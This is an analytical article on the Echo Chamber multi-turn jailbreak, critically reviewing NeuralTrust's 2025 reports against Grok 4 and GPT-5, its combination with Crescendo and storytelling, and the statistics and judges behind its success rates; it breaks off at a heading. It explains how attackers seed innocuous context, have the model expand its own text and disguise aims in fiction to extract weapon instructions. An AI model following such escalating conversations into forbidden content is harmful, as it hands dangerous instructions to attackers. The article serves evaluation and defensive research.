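# The Echo Chamber jailbreak: NeuralTrust's 2025 reports on Grok 4 and GPT-5

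## How the Echo Chamber jailbreak is meant to work

On 23 June 2025, the Barcelona security company NeuralTrust published *Echo Chamber* (2025), a blog post introducing a method for getting AI chatbots to give answers their developers had trained them to refuse. On 11 July, two days after xAI released Grok 4, the company reported that Echo Chamber had worked on the model when combined with Crescendo, an older method from Microsoft. On 8 August, one day after OpenAI released GPT-5, NeuralTrust's *GPT-5 Jailbreak with Echo Chamber and Storytelling* (Jordà, 2025) reported that Echo Chamber had succeeded against the variant gpt-5-chat, this time using a story to disguise the aim.

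### Refusals, safeguards and the conversation history

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to produce a plausible continuation of whatever text it receives. Such a model can often write things its developer does not want it to, such as instructions for a weapon, so developers train it further to refuse. A jailbreak is input that gets the model to produce the content anyway. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024), the paper that introduced Crescendo, describes jailbreaks as narrowing the gap between what a model can do and what it is willing to do.

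Safety training is only one safeguard. A developer, or a business that builds on the model, can also give it a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's first message. Filters may check what the user sends and what the model returns. These layers can fail separately. When Russinovich and colleagues tried Crescendo by hand on Google's Gemini Pro, the model produced the forbidden text for all ten tasks, but a filter blocked the output on two of them. The researchers confirmed this by running the model without the filter. A tester can therefore truthfully report a jailbreak of the model even when an ordinary user would never have received the answer.

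The model keeps no running memory of a chat, so at every turn the software around it sends back the whole exchange so far, including the model's own answers, as one long text. This input is usually called the context window, as the essay *"Disregard that!" attacks* explains. Because it contains the earlier answers, the model can understand a request to shorten "that last bit". *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) writes the user's prompts as p and the model's responses as r. In that notation, the model produces its third answer, r₃, from the sequence p₁, r₁, p₂, r₂, p₃.

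A multi-turn attack depends on the conversation history. It spreads a jailbreak over several messages, none of which has to look harmful on its own. NeuralTrust's later research paper, *The Echo Chamber Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreak* (Alobaid, Jordà Roca and colleagues, 2026), acknowledges that systems without a conversation history may resist Echo Chamber better. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025), a survey of red-teaming methods, makes the same point about Crescendo.

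A filter that checks one message at a time works with far less than the model does. A request to say more about the previous paragraph is harmless taken alone, and nearly everyone who sends one means no harm. Pignati (2025), in *Grok-4 Jailbreak*, NeuralTrust's current account of the July attack, likens such messages to requests for a paraphrase or summary, which a filter would rate among the safest. The aim exists only in the sequence. (The argument is weaker for filters on the output, because the last answer has to contain the forbidden content in plain view, as it did with Gemini Pro.)

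Safety training can have the same weakness. Bullwinkel and colleagues studied a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, that other researchers had hardened with "circuit breakers", extra training that disrupts the model's processing of harmful content. In those researchers' tests, the defence cut the average success rate of a range of single-message attacks to 3.8%. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that automated Crescendo attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time. Their figure is approximate because another language model scored the attempts and its verdicts did not always match their own definition of success, but the gap is hard to explain by scoring alone.

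### Echo Chamber, Crescendo and storytelling

In an Echo Chamber attack, the user opens with innocuous-looking material that only hints at the subject, and does not state the harmful aim. Once the model has written something, the user asks it to expand on its own text. NeuralTrust calls this context poisoning, meaning that the conversation fills up with material that makes a later harmful answer more likely. The attack gets its name because the model produces the dangerous wording itself, and each answer becomes input for the next. According to the company, the attack relies on the model's tendency to stay consistent with what it has already written.

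SecurityWeek's *New AI Jailbreak Bypasses Guardrails With Ease* explains the idea with two zones. The model answers messages in the green zone but refuses any in the red zone, and after a refusal the attacker loses the conversation. The model's replies to green messages also count as green, so the attacker can build on them. The zones are a useful way to picture the attacker's task, though nobody has shown that they correspond to anything inside a model.

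Crescendo is more direct. The user opens with a general question about the subject, then makes a series of requests, each building on the previous answer and going a little further. Russinovich and colleagues compare this with the "foot-in-the-door" tactic from psychology, in which someone who has agreed to a small request becomes more likely to agree to a larger one. According to a later description from USENIX, the computing association, each step is benign on its own and only the series leads to forbidden content.

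People usually distinguish Crescendo from Echo Chamber by who leads the conversation, but the two differ less on this than the descriptions suggest. According to a statement in The Hacker News' *Echo Chamber Jailbreak Tricks LLMs* (2025), Crescendo steers the conversation, while SecurityWeek writes that Echo Chamber never tells the model where to go. Alobaid and colleagues say that Echo Chamber leads the model to fill in the blanks. But Crescendo also works by pointing back to the model's own replies, and Alobaid and colleagues themselves call Echo Chamber a "gradual escalation method". In both methods, a person, or a program acting for one, decides which of the model's sentences to pursue.

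Storytelling puts the request inside a fiction. The story, which Jordà calls a "camouflage layer", turns a request for instructions into a request to continue the plot. Jailbreaks had used fictional frames before August 2025. In April, CERT/CC, a US centre that publishes notes on software flaws, described one built on an imagined scenario that affected ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and several other chatbots. NeuralTrust had also noted in its June report that Echo Chamber worked particularly well when its opening resembled a story or a hypothetical discussion, so the August version seems to emphasize an existing part of the method more than add a new one.

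TechTalks' *‘Echo chamber’ jailbreak attack bypasses GPT-5’s new safety system* (2025) suggests why a story might work well on GPT-5 in particular. OpenAI had trained the model to give "safe completions". When information could be used for good or harm, the model may give a limited or high-level answer instead of refusing outright. TechTalks argues that a harmless-looking story makes a helpful answer seem appropriate, so this training ends up helping the attacker. This is a reasonable guess, but Jordà did not compare GPT-5 with a model that lacked the new training, and NeuralTrust had already reported successes against several older models.

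NeuralTrust combined Echo Chamber with other techniques for practical reasons. On Grok 4, Echo Chamber moved the conversation towards the aim, but "it wasn't sufficient on its own", the company wrote, as quoted in SecurityWeek's *Grok-4 Falls to a Jailbreak Two Days After Its Release*. Two more Crescendo-style turns completed the attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Grok-4 Jailbroken Two Days After Release Using Combined Attack* adds that the first prompts were too direct and triggered the model's safeguards. Alobaid and colleagues write that the general difficulty is that the conversation loops or drifts away from the aim, and that a more pointed technique can sometimes bring it back. With GPT-5, Jordà used the story to keep the requests from looking like ones the model should refuse.

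Ahmad Alobaid, the NeuralTrust researcher behind Echo Chamber, gave a broader reason for combining attacks in written comments for TechTalks' *Jailbreaking Grok-4* (2025). He said that single attacks often rely on patterns that models have already learned to guard against, while a combination can open a path that the developer has not defended. He may well be right, but NeuralTrust's success rates for Grok 4 are for the combination, so they don't measure how much Echo Chamber added to what Crescendo would have achieved alone.

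### What the company measured and what it inferred

NeuralTrust also offers an explanation of why the method works, but it has much less evidence for this than for its description of what the user does and what the model returns. Its June report describes a manipulation of "the model's internal state" that gradually erodes resistance. Jordà describes a "consistency pressure" that keeps the model within the story world already established. Alobaid and colleagues name two tendencies, a consistency bias and a completion bias, which is a readiness to fill gaps.

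All of these tests treated the model as a black box, so the testers saw only the text that went in and came out. The June report counted an attempt as a success if harmful content appeared without a refusal or a safety warning. Such a count can show that a method works but not why, and the 2026 paper contains no test that isolates either bias. The claim about internal state is trivially true in one sense, because any new input changes a model's computations. The interesting claim is that the earlier conversation makes the model more likely to answer a request it would otherwise have refused.

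Alobaid also told TechTalks that models are "still catching up when it comes to reading between the lines." This differs from the theory that a model is under pressure to agree with its earlier answers, which would call for training it to break off from them. A model that misses the implied aim has no resistance to erode, and would instead need training to infer a purpose from a whole conversation. Repetition may also play a part, since Alobaid and colleagues cite work arguing that some multi-turn attacks succeed in much the same way as repeated attempts would.

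Some of NeuralTrust's observations are hard to reconcile with the idea that the attack gradually wears down a model's resistance. Most of the successful attacks in the June report took only one to three turns, and in one trial Grok 4 gave the forbidden answer in a single turn. In its first turn, a model has no earlier replies to stay consistent with. Pignati says that this single turn came after the Echo Chamber opening, so the count may leave out part of the conversation. If it does, it is unclear what NeuralTrust means by a turn.

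An experiment could settle a good deal of this. Take the final request of a successful attack and put it to the same model many times, with the earlier conversation and without it. There is a snag, which is that the final request usually refers back to earlier text and means little alone. A version that spells out the reference would be more openly harmful, and the model might refuse it for that reason only. A fair test would therefore need further comparisons:

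- the same final request, spelled out, after an equally long conversation on a neutral subject;
- the real conversation, word for word, but with the model's answers presented as text that the user had pasted in;
- the plain forbidden request, with as many fresh tries as the attack had turns.

If the attack still worked with the pasted-in answers, the content of the conversation would be enough to explain why, without appealing to the model's consistency with its own earlier answers.

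Bullwinkel and colleagues did something close to this for Crescendo. They took five successful conversations, kept the final harmful answer fixed, and varied how many of the preceding turns the model received with it. They then applied a classifier to the model's internal representation of each token (a word or piece of a word), which is a list of 4,096 numbers. They had trained the classifier to separate harmful from benign text on ordinary single-turn examples, where it was right more than 99% of the time. As they included more of the conversation, the classifier labelled fewer of the answer's tokens harmful. The sharpest drop usually came with the first added turn.

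Next they passed the whole history to the model as a single user message, so that nothing marked the earlier answers as the model's own. The attack generally still worked, with nearly identical results. This supports NeuralTrust's explanation in part, since the earlier conversation does seem to change something inside the model that affects refusal. But it counts against the other part, a pressure towards self-consistency, which ought to weaken once the words no longer appear to be the model's own. Getting the model to write the dangerous text may matter simply because the user then does not have to write it, so a filter on the user's messages has nothing to catch.

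How far this carries over to Echo Chamber on Grok 4 or GPT-5 is uncertain, because the study covers a different attack on a much smaller model, and Bullwinkel and colleagues offer their account only as a possible explanation. Still, the study is better evidence about causes than anything in NeuralTrust's reports.

### The company and the origin of the method

Nearly all the early information about Echo Chamber came from a company that sells protection against it. NeuralTrust, founded in 2024, sells TrustGate, an AI gateway that screens traffic between users and a model, and TrustTest, a red-teaming product that attacks a customer's system to find its weaknesses. In a statement dated 26 June 2025, three days after the first report, NeuralTrust (2025) announced that both products already included Echo Chamber, claimed success rates above 90% in some categories, and called the method a "worldwide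 benchmark". Jordà's post on GPT-5 ends by recommending red teaming and a gateway.

NeuralTrust proposes checking whole conversations instead of single messages. This is a sensible response to multi-turn attacks, but it is also what TrustGate does, according to Pignati. That gives NeuralTrust a reason to present the attack as new and beyond the reach of ordinary filters. It doesn't make the findings false, and a firm that tests chatbots for a living is well placed to discover such an attack.

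The Grok 4 report has also changed since the press covered it. A July 2025 index of the company's blog shows that NeuralTrust first published it under Alobaid's name, with the title "Grok-4 Jailbreak with Echo Chamber and Crescendo". The page now has a different title and names Alessandro Pignati as its author. It is still dated 11 July 2025 but lists its last update as October 2026. The articles in SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine are more reliable sources for what the company said at the time.

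Alobaid told SecurityWeek that he "stumbled" on the method while testing language models. He had not been looking for a new jailbreak, and at first he thought something was wrong. The company stated that it discovered the method during routine testing of its own security platform, which fits his account.

*AI Security Turning Point* (Abdullahi, 2025), an article on the technology site TechRepublic, attributes the research to Alobaid and names Nick Gamb of MindGardenAI as the first to report the story. A correction in an editor's note from January 2026 credits MindGardenAI with "originally reporting the news", a credit for the reporting, not the discovery.

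## NeuralTrust's reports of June to August 2025

NeuralTrust provided less evidence in each successive report. In June the company published success rates for eight kinds of content, along with the total number of attempts. In July it published three success rates for Grok 4, and in August it reported a single success against GPT-5.

### June: eight categories

For its June test, NeuralTrust adapted the list of forbidden tasks that Russinovich and colleagues had drawn up for Crescendo, which has eight categories. It reported that Echo Chamber succeeded:

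- over 90% of the time for sexism, violence, hate speech and pornography;
- about 80% of the time for misinformation and self-harm;
- over 40% of the time for profanity and illegal activity.

The average success rate is about 75% if each category counts equally. The company has since repeated the figure of "over 90%", which applies only to the half of the categories where the attack did best.

It is unclear which models these figures describe. NeuralTrust names five in the post's summary: GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o from OpenAI, and Gemini-2.0-flash-lite and Gemini-2.5-flash from Google. But it mentions only "two leading LLMs" in the section on the test. An email to an Auburn University mailing list that month included NeuralTrust's summary with all five names, so the company did not add the longer list later. Three of the five (nano, mini and flash-lite) are small, cheap models,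 and success against them is weaker evidence about the best chatbots of the time than success against GPT-4o.

The number of attempts doesn't add up either. NeuralTrust reports 200 per model, but the method it describes gives 160. It made ten attempts in each of eight categories with each of two versions of the steering material, the innocuous text that sets up the subject. The discrepancy is probably a slip and barely affects the rates, but each model got only about 20 attempts per category.

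A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives a sense of how much uncertainty that leaves. If k of n attempts succeed and p = k/n, the 95% interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

A success rate above 90% in 20 attempts requires at least 19 successes, and the 95% confidence interval for 19 of 20 is 76% to 99%. A rate above 40% requires at least 9 successes, and the interval for 9 of 20 is 26% to 66%. The gap between the best and worst categories is therefore probably real, but the individual rates are imprecise.

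The category names may also make the results sound worse than they were. Only one of the fifteen tasks on the Crescendo list comes under violence. It is a story in which two men fight and one cuts the other with a knife. NeuralTrust did not publish its prompts, so its version may have been harsher. If it kept the original task, a success under "violence" was a violent scene of a kind common in novels. Instructions for making weapons or drugs come under illegal activities, where the three tasks cover a Molotov cocktail, methamphetamine and botulinum toxin.

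NeuralTrust sought instructions of this kind in every attack it demonstrated that summer. In June a researcher, steering the conversation by hand, got a model to write a Molotov cocktail manual it had just refused to write. The attacks in the Grok 4 and GPT-5 reports had the same objective, so the June figure that applies to them is "over 40%".

In its statement of 26 June, NeuralTrust put "illegal instructions" among the categories with success rates above 90%, whereas its own post had put illegal activity in the lowest group. The statement also lists DeepSeek among the providers whose guardrails the attack had bypassed, though the June post mentions no test of a DeepSeek model. The post's explanation of the rates is also inconsistent. It calls the four categories with the highest rates "the most tightly guarded", but attributes the low rates for profanity and illegal activity to "stricter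 enforcement".

NeuralTrust counted any "harmful, restricted, or policy-violating content" without a refusal or warning as a success, but does not explain who or what made that judgement. It concedes that some ambiguous or incomplete outputs led to "occasional false positives", but does not say how many. Russinovich and colleagues assessed their results more carefully. They used GPT-4 as a judge, had a second GPT-4 judge check the first one's reasoning, and read the highest-scoring answers themselves.

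In the June post, NeuralTrust also claims that Echo Chamber outperforms "many existing jailbreak techniques" because it needs as few as three turns and they need ten or more. It ran none of those techniques. Crescendo is the obvious rival, and in its inventors' automated tests on GPT-4, the shortest successful attack took two turns for the Molotov cocktail and for methamphetamine, and three for the toxin. These best cases don't show that Crescendo is faster, but they make the contrast with "ten or more" look weak.

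Measuring how often the models complied with plain requests would have been even more useful than testing a rival method. Some tasks on the Crescendo list seem to need little persuasion. GPT-4 wrote a blog post calling climate change a hoax after a single Crescendo turn, which is hard to distinguish from simply asking. NeuralTrust showed that one model refused one direct request, for the Molotov cocktail manual. It gave no refusal rates for the other categories, so the 80% or 90% success rates may include content that the models would have written if asked directly.

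### July: three rates for Grok 4

For Grok 4, NeuralTrust hand-picked three objectives from the Crescendo list, all illegal activities. SecurityWeek reported that Echo Chamber and Crescendo combined succeeded 67% of the time for the Molotov cocktail, 50% for methamphetamine and 30% for the toxin. The average is 49%, in line with the June figure of "over 40%" for illegal activity, although both the model and the attack were different.

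Pignati gives more of the set-up. The testers worked by hand on the live Grok 4 API, the interface that developers use, between 9 and 11 July. They gave the model no system prompt and reset the session to start clean. They counted a success when the model produced step-by-step harmful output that matched the objective. This is stricter than the June definition, which any "restricted" content could meet, so the June and July rates do not form a single series. (Pignati's description comes from the rewritten page, and the wording in July 2025 may have been different.)

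Pignati does not give the number of attempts. SecurityWeek, Infosecurity Magazine, TechTalks, CSO Online's *New Grok-4 AI breached within 48 hours using ‘whispered’ jailbreaks* and Adversa AI's *Towards Secure AI Week 28* (2025) all reported the three rates soon after NeuralTrust published them, but they do not give the number either.

If NeuralTrust made the same number of attempts for each objective and rounded to whole percentages, the smallest number that fits the rates of 67%, 50% and 30% is 30 attempts per objective, with 20, 15 and 9 successes. Below 100 attempts, a rounded rate of 50% requires an even number. The only even numbers below 30 that can produce 67% are 6, 12, 18 and 24, and none of them can produce 30%, since their nearest results are 33%, 33%, 28% and 29%.

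But a tester working by hand may well make more attempts at one objective than another. In that case 15 attempts in total would be enough: 2 successes out of 3, 1 out of 2, and 3 out of 10. The rounding may also have been looser. CSO Online writes "about" 50% and 30%, and 4, 3 and 2 successes out of 6 would roughly fit that. The number of attempts makes a large difference to what the rates mean:

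| Reported rate | Smallest count that fits | 95% interval | Count with 30 attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 2 of 3 | 21–94% | 20 of 30 | 49–81% |
| 50% | 1 of 2 | 9–91% | 15 of 30 | 33–67% |
| 30% | 3 of 10 | 11–60% | 9 of 30 | 17–48% |

If NeuralTrust made 30 attempts at each objective, the attack on Grok 4 fairly clearly worked more often for the Molotov cocktail than for the toxin. If it made the fewest attempts that could produce the reported percentages, even that ranking could be luck. Still, if the percentages are accurate, the attack worked at least six times across the three objectives.

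The intervals also assume that the testers followed the same procedure each time and counted every attempt. Nobody has said whether the 67% includes the failures from before the team made its prompts subtler. If NeuralTrust left them out, the figure is the attack's success rate after tuning, which is reasonable to measure but differs from the rate across all attempts.

An attack's reported success rate can depend heavily on how the tester counts successes. Russinovich and colleagues ran their automated Crescendo attack ten times on each of 50 tasks against GPT-4. It succeeded in 56.2% of runs on average, and at least once on 98.0% of the tasks. NeuralTrust's rates appear to be averages over runs, but NeuralTrust did not give the counts needed to confirm this.

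Bullwinkel and colleagues, who published in the same month and used some of the same objectives, did state that they ran 20 automated trials. Twenty trials can only give rates that are multiples of 5%, but most of their rates are not, such as 55.6% for the Molotov cocktail on the ordinary Llama model. Some trials must therefore have dropped out of the count. Readers cannot check the Grok 4 figures in this way.

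NeuralTrust again reported no success rate for plain requests. This omission matters more for Grok 4 because some users were finding that it refused very little. In *xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a user described getting alarming answers while deliberately avoiding role-play and Crescendo-like escalation. NeuralTrust's too-direct prompts did fail, so the model had some resistance. But if it answered plain requests for the same instructions even a fifth of the time, the attack would be responsible for much less than the full 67% success rate.

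Others also slightly overstated the results when they retold them. Adversa AI, which also sells red-teaming software, described the one single-turn success as "some cases". Its introduction mentions success rates "above 60% on prohibited content", but only one of the three objectives had a rate that high.

### August: one success on GPT-5

The August report gives no success rate. Jordà tried one objective on gpt-5-chat, the Molotov cocktail again, and reported the result as "successful instance observed". One success is enough to show that the attack was possible and to support a claim to have jailbroken GPT-5 within a day. How often the attack works remains unknown, because the success could have come on the first attempt or the fiftieth.

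NeuralTrust also claimed that the attack needed no openly malicious prompt, writing in the current version of the page that GPT-5 produced the instructions "without a single explicitly unsafe prompt". But the three-turn conversation opened with a request for sentences containing a short list of words, two of which together name the weapon.

NeuralTrust's claim is true if "explicitly unsafe" means asking outright for something forbidden, because no single message asked for instructions. The first asked for sentences, and the later ones asked for more of the story. People mention Molotov cocktails for many reasons, and a chatbot that refused every message containing the term would be no use to a historian or a novelist.

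NeuralTrust had claimed more than this. In June it wrote that the attack's early prompts "avoid trigger phrases" and that never stating the harmful concept was "central to its stealth". SecurityWeek described the key element as never introducing a dangerous word that might trigger a filter. But in the GPT-5 conversation, the user used the weapon's name in the first message. (In one of the Crescendo conversations that Russinovich and colleagues published, the user got further without it, and the name first appeared in a reply from Gemini Ultra.) A crude keyword filter would have flagged Jordà's opening message, along with many innocent ones. The excerpt is decent evidence that GPT-5 failed to detect where the story was heading, but it gives little support to the idea that a filter reading one message at a time would have found nothing to flag.

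### The 2026 rewrites

NeuralTrust has rewritten its pages on GPT-5 and Grok 4, and dates the last update of each to October 2026. An older copy of Jordà's post is still online at another address on the company's site, so readers can compare the two versions.

The new GPT-5 page still relies on the same single success, but now presents it alongside much larger numbers. Its "GPT-5 Security Profile" table includes a success rate of over 90% for Echo Chamber on violence and hate speech. The source column dates that figure to June 2025, before GPT-5 was released, so it cannot be a result for that model. A reader who skips the column will probably assume the figure describes GPT-5.

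NeuralTrust has also expanded its account of the method, from Jordà's one objective to three target categories: violent content, hate speech and "procedural harmful information". It gives no GPT-5 result for hate speech. It describes the Molotov cocktail as a "proxy" for violent content, which moves that objective from illegal activities, where Echo Chamber had succeeded over 40% of the time, to a category where it had succeeded over 90%. Pignati still puts the objective under illegal activities on the Grok 4 page, as the Crescendo list does.

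The Grok 4 page includes a table recommending NeuralTrust products for different kinds of deployment. It also states some of the findings more firmly. The company wrote in July 2025, according to SecurityWeek, that the extra Crescendo push "typically succeeds within two iterations", after which the model either refuses or gives in. Pignati writes that it succeeded within two turns "in every case" where Echo Chamber had "established a foothold". That could be true by definition, if a foothold means a conversation that went on to succeed.

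Pignati reports a 10% success rate for the combined attack on a "hardened" GPT-4o, compared with 30–67% on Grok 4, but gives no source for the GPT-4o figure, and none of the July 2025 coverage mentions such a test. Elsewhere the page describes the company's own June results as "independent research by NeuralTrust".

Pignati also credits Crescendo with "a 10 out of 10 success rate" against GPT-4 and other models. In the original paper, this means that the attack succeeded at least once on each of ten tasks. Russinovich and colleagues allowed themselves up to four attempts at each task, and usually edited and resubmitted any question the model refused. Pignati adds that the attacks took fewer than five turns on average, but that figure comes from the separate automated tests.

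The worst error is in the page's summary, which says multi-turn attacks succeed in 92.78% of "enterprise test environments as of 2026" and cites "NeuralTrust Red Team Data, 2026". The same number had appeared in November 2025 in a report from Cisco, which also sells AI security products. In that report, *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) ran automated attacks on eight open-weight models, which anyone can download, and used an LLM judge to score the results. Multi-turn success rates ranged from 25.86% for Google's small Gemma-3-1B-IT to 92.78% for Mistral Large-2, with an average of 64.21%.

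Someone most likely took the 92.78% from Cisco's report, where it was the top figure, and lost track of what it measured. NeuralTrust could have arrived at the number independently, but a match to two decimal places for a different quantity is very unlikely to be chance, and the page's list of sources includes neither Cisco's report nor any NeuralTrust data set. The other statistic in the same sentence also has unclear sourcing. Pignati claims that 73% of production deployments have an exploitable vulnerability, citing NeuralTrust's data in the summary and a Gartner survey further down.

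In any case, 92.78% would be far too high as a general rate for businesses. In May 2026 Cisco published *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a follow-up on closed models. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), it covered 15 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and multi-turn attacks succeeded between 7.9% and 88.3% of the time, depending on the model.

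## Controlled tests of the method

NeuralTrust's research paper on Echo Chamber appeared in January 2026 and is much better evidence than the company's 2025 reports. Alobaid and colleagues automated the attack, compared it with two other attacks on the same tasks, and published enough detail for readers to calculate how many attempts succeeded. Three of the four authors work for NeuralTrust. The fourth, Carlos Castillo, is at the Catalan research institution ICREA and Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona.

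### Seven models and twelve tasks

Alobaid and colleagues chose the twelve tasks from AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, using the selection procedure from the Crescendo paper. GPT-4 sorted the requests into violence, hacking, fraud and misinformation, and the three most harmful in each category went into the test. The seven target models came from OpenAI and Google. For comparison, the researchers also ran Crescendo and DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a fixed single-message jailbreak that users had shared online.

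Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the attacker's messages, judged the answers, and was also one of the seven targets. The researchers checked that every target refused the twelve requests when asked directly, a comparison that the 2025 reports mostly lacked.

Echo Chamber succeeded in 45.0% of runs, Crescendo in 28.6% and DAN in 9.5%. The paper gives only percentages, but its appendix breaks them down by task and by model, and one simple set of counts fits them all:

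| Target model | Echo Chamber | Crescendo | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 of 11 | 4 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 11 | 4 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6 of 11 | 3 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 of 11 | 2 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| GPT-5 nano | 2 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| All | 36 of 80 | 24 of 84 | 8 of 84 |
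| 95% interval | 35–56% | 20–39% | 5–18% |

Twelve tasks and seven models make 84 combinations, so each attack apparently had one run per combination. The breakdowns show that four Echo Chamber runs are missing: a bomb-making task on GPT-5 mini, a government-hacking task on Gemini 2.5 Pro, an identity-theft task on Gemini 2.5 Flash and a fake-news task on GPT-4.1 mini. The paper doesn't explain the gaps, though it mentions that the attacking model sometimes refused to write attacks. The gaps barely affect the overall success rate, which would be 43% if all four runs had failed and 48% if all four had succeeded.

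### The lead over Crescendo

The intervals in the table assume that the runs were independent, but they were not, because runs on the same task share its difficulty. Echo Chamber succeeded on all seven models when the task was to design an assassination weapon, and on none when it was to write a computer virus. Seven successes on one easy task are weaker evidence than seven on different tasks.

A standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per task and ρ measures how similar the outcomes within a task are. For Echo Chamber, ρ is about 0.25, based on the paper's counts for each task. On that estimate, the 80 runs are equivalent to about 33 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 29–62%.

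Both attacks were tested on the same tasks, so comparing them task by task avoids part of this problem. Echo Chamber did better on eight tasks and Crescendo on two, with two ties. If the attacks were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 11% of the time. Much of the lead comes from the weapon task, where Echo Chamber succeeded seven times and Crescendo once. Without that task, the success rates are 40% for Echo Chamber and 30% for Crescendo.

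Two of the fraud tasks are almost the same request for help with identity theft, worded differently. Crescendo succeeded on two of the seven models with one wording and on six with the other. Since each combination had only one run, it is impossible to tell whether the wording mattered or the difference was due to chance.

NeuralTrust may also have run Crescendo below its full strength, which would make Echo Chamber look better by comparison. In NeuralTrust's test, Crescendo succeeded in only 5 of 24 runs on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. In *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), it succeeded on 67.3% of 159 harmful tasks with GPT-4o as the target. That study compared five multi-turn attacks, not including Echo Chamber, under the same limits on turns and retries, and counted a success only when three LLM judges agreed. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the target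 models differed and NeuralTrust had picked especially harmful tasks.

The paper also doesn't state how many turns each attack could take, and such limits can greatly affect success rates. When Zhang and colleagues cut the budget of another attack, ActorBreaker, its success rate on GPT-4o fell from 64.8% to 30.8%.

Alobaid and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that Echo Chamber outperforms the other attacks "across models, categories, and objectives". Crescendo did better on GPT-5 nano and on fraud, where it succeeded in 14 of 21 runs and Echo Chamber in 10 of 20. On GPT-5 mini both attacks succeeded twice, and Echo Chamber has the higher percentage only because one of its runs is missing. Echo Chamber's 25% success rate for misinformation is far below the roughly 80% that SecurityWeek reported, citing NeuralTrust, in June 2025, though the tasks and most of the models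 had changed.

### What the test implies about GPT-5

The results for OpenAI's newer models bear most on the August 2025 claim. Echo Chamber succeeded in 4 of 23 runs on GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano together, compared with 6 of 12 on GPT-4.1 and 6 of 11 on GPT-4.1 mini. A gap this large between the two generations would arise by chance about 3% of the time, though this calculation ignores the fact that the runs shared tasks. Crescendo succeeded in 5 of 24 runs on each generation. Echo Chamber therefore had a clear advantage over Crescendo on the GPT-4.1 models but not on the GPT-5 models.

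Zhang and colleagues also found GPT-5 harder to jailbreak than GPT-4o. All five of their attacks succeeded less often on it, and Crescendo's success rate fell from 67.3% to 18.3%. Because they used different tasks and judges, their results make it more likely that the low rate in NeuralTrust's test reflects a real improvement in the model.

These results are consistent with Jordà's report. A tester who keeps trying will eventually succeed with an attack that works about one time in six, and the 95% confidence interval for 4 successes out of 23 is 7% to 37%. The automated test also left out gpt-5-chat, the variant Jordà attacked, and used Echo Chamber alone, without the added storytelling. The results do make it less likely that GPT-5 was easy to jailbreak this way, which readers of the August report could easily have assumed.

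Of the twelve tasks, bomb-making is the closest to Jordà's Molotov cocktail test. Echo Chamber failed this task on GPT-5 nano, and the GPT-5 mini run is one of the four missing. Echo Chamber succeeded four times on these two models, twice on hacking tasks and twice on the weapon task, where it worked on every target.

### How reliable the judge was

Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the answers in two stages. It first decided whether an answer met the objective and gave a short reason. It then compared the answer with written descriptions of success and failure for that task.

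The descriptions are clearly better than the vague definition of success that NeuralTrust used in June 2025. A crude judge can be very inaccurate. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) describes a yes-or-no jailbreak judge that reported success on 61–70% of harmless prompts, even though they contained no attack, because it was in effect detecting the absence of a refusal.

Even so, the standard for success may have been low. In Alobaid and colleagues' example, an answer about a Molotov cocktail counts as a success if it contains the ingredients "and/or" instructions, so a list of ingredients alone would pass. Both stages also used the same model, which could easily repeat its own mistake. The researchers checked by hand only the "highest-performing prompts and questions". This would catch false successes among the strongest cases, but not among the borderline ones, where a judge is most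 likely to err. It also would not catch successes that the judge had missed.

Using a Gemini model to judge other Gemini models could also bias the results. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that LLM judges favour their own outputs and that their error rates differ between target models. There is little sign of such a bias here, since Echo Chamber succeeded at similar rates on Google's models (20 of 34 runs, or 59%) and the two GPT-4.1 models (12 of 23, or 52%).

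*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six such judges with human labels. The best, JADES, wrongly passed 5.8% of failed attempts in one data set and 3.9% in another. The judge from JailbreakBench, which gives a single overall verdict much like Gemini's first pass, did worse. On 330 answers that excluded outright refusals, Mu's percentages imply that it correctly passed 55 of 73 real successes and wrongly passed 30 of 257 failures. More than a third of the 85 successes it reported were therefore false, but the total was not very far above the true 73 because it also missed 18 real successes.

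Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of such errors. If α is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly passes, the expected reported rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

When α is small, the second term can make up most of the result, so the GPT-5 figures are the ones in the paper most sensitive to judge errors. A judge with the JailbreakBench error rates would mark two or three of 23 runs as successful even if all of them had failed, and NeuralTrust's judge marked four.

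That comparison is probably too pessimistic. Many failed runs on GPT-5 may have ended in outright refusals, which are easy to recognise, and NeuralTrust's second stage should have removed some errors. Gemini models can also be decent judges. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), the researchers agreed with a judge built on Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 91% of 80 answers chosen to be harder than average. Still, two false successes would halve Echo Chamber's rate on the GPT-5 models.

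### Conversation or repeated attempts

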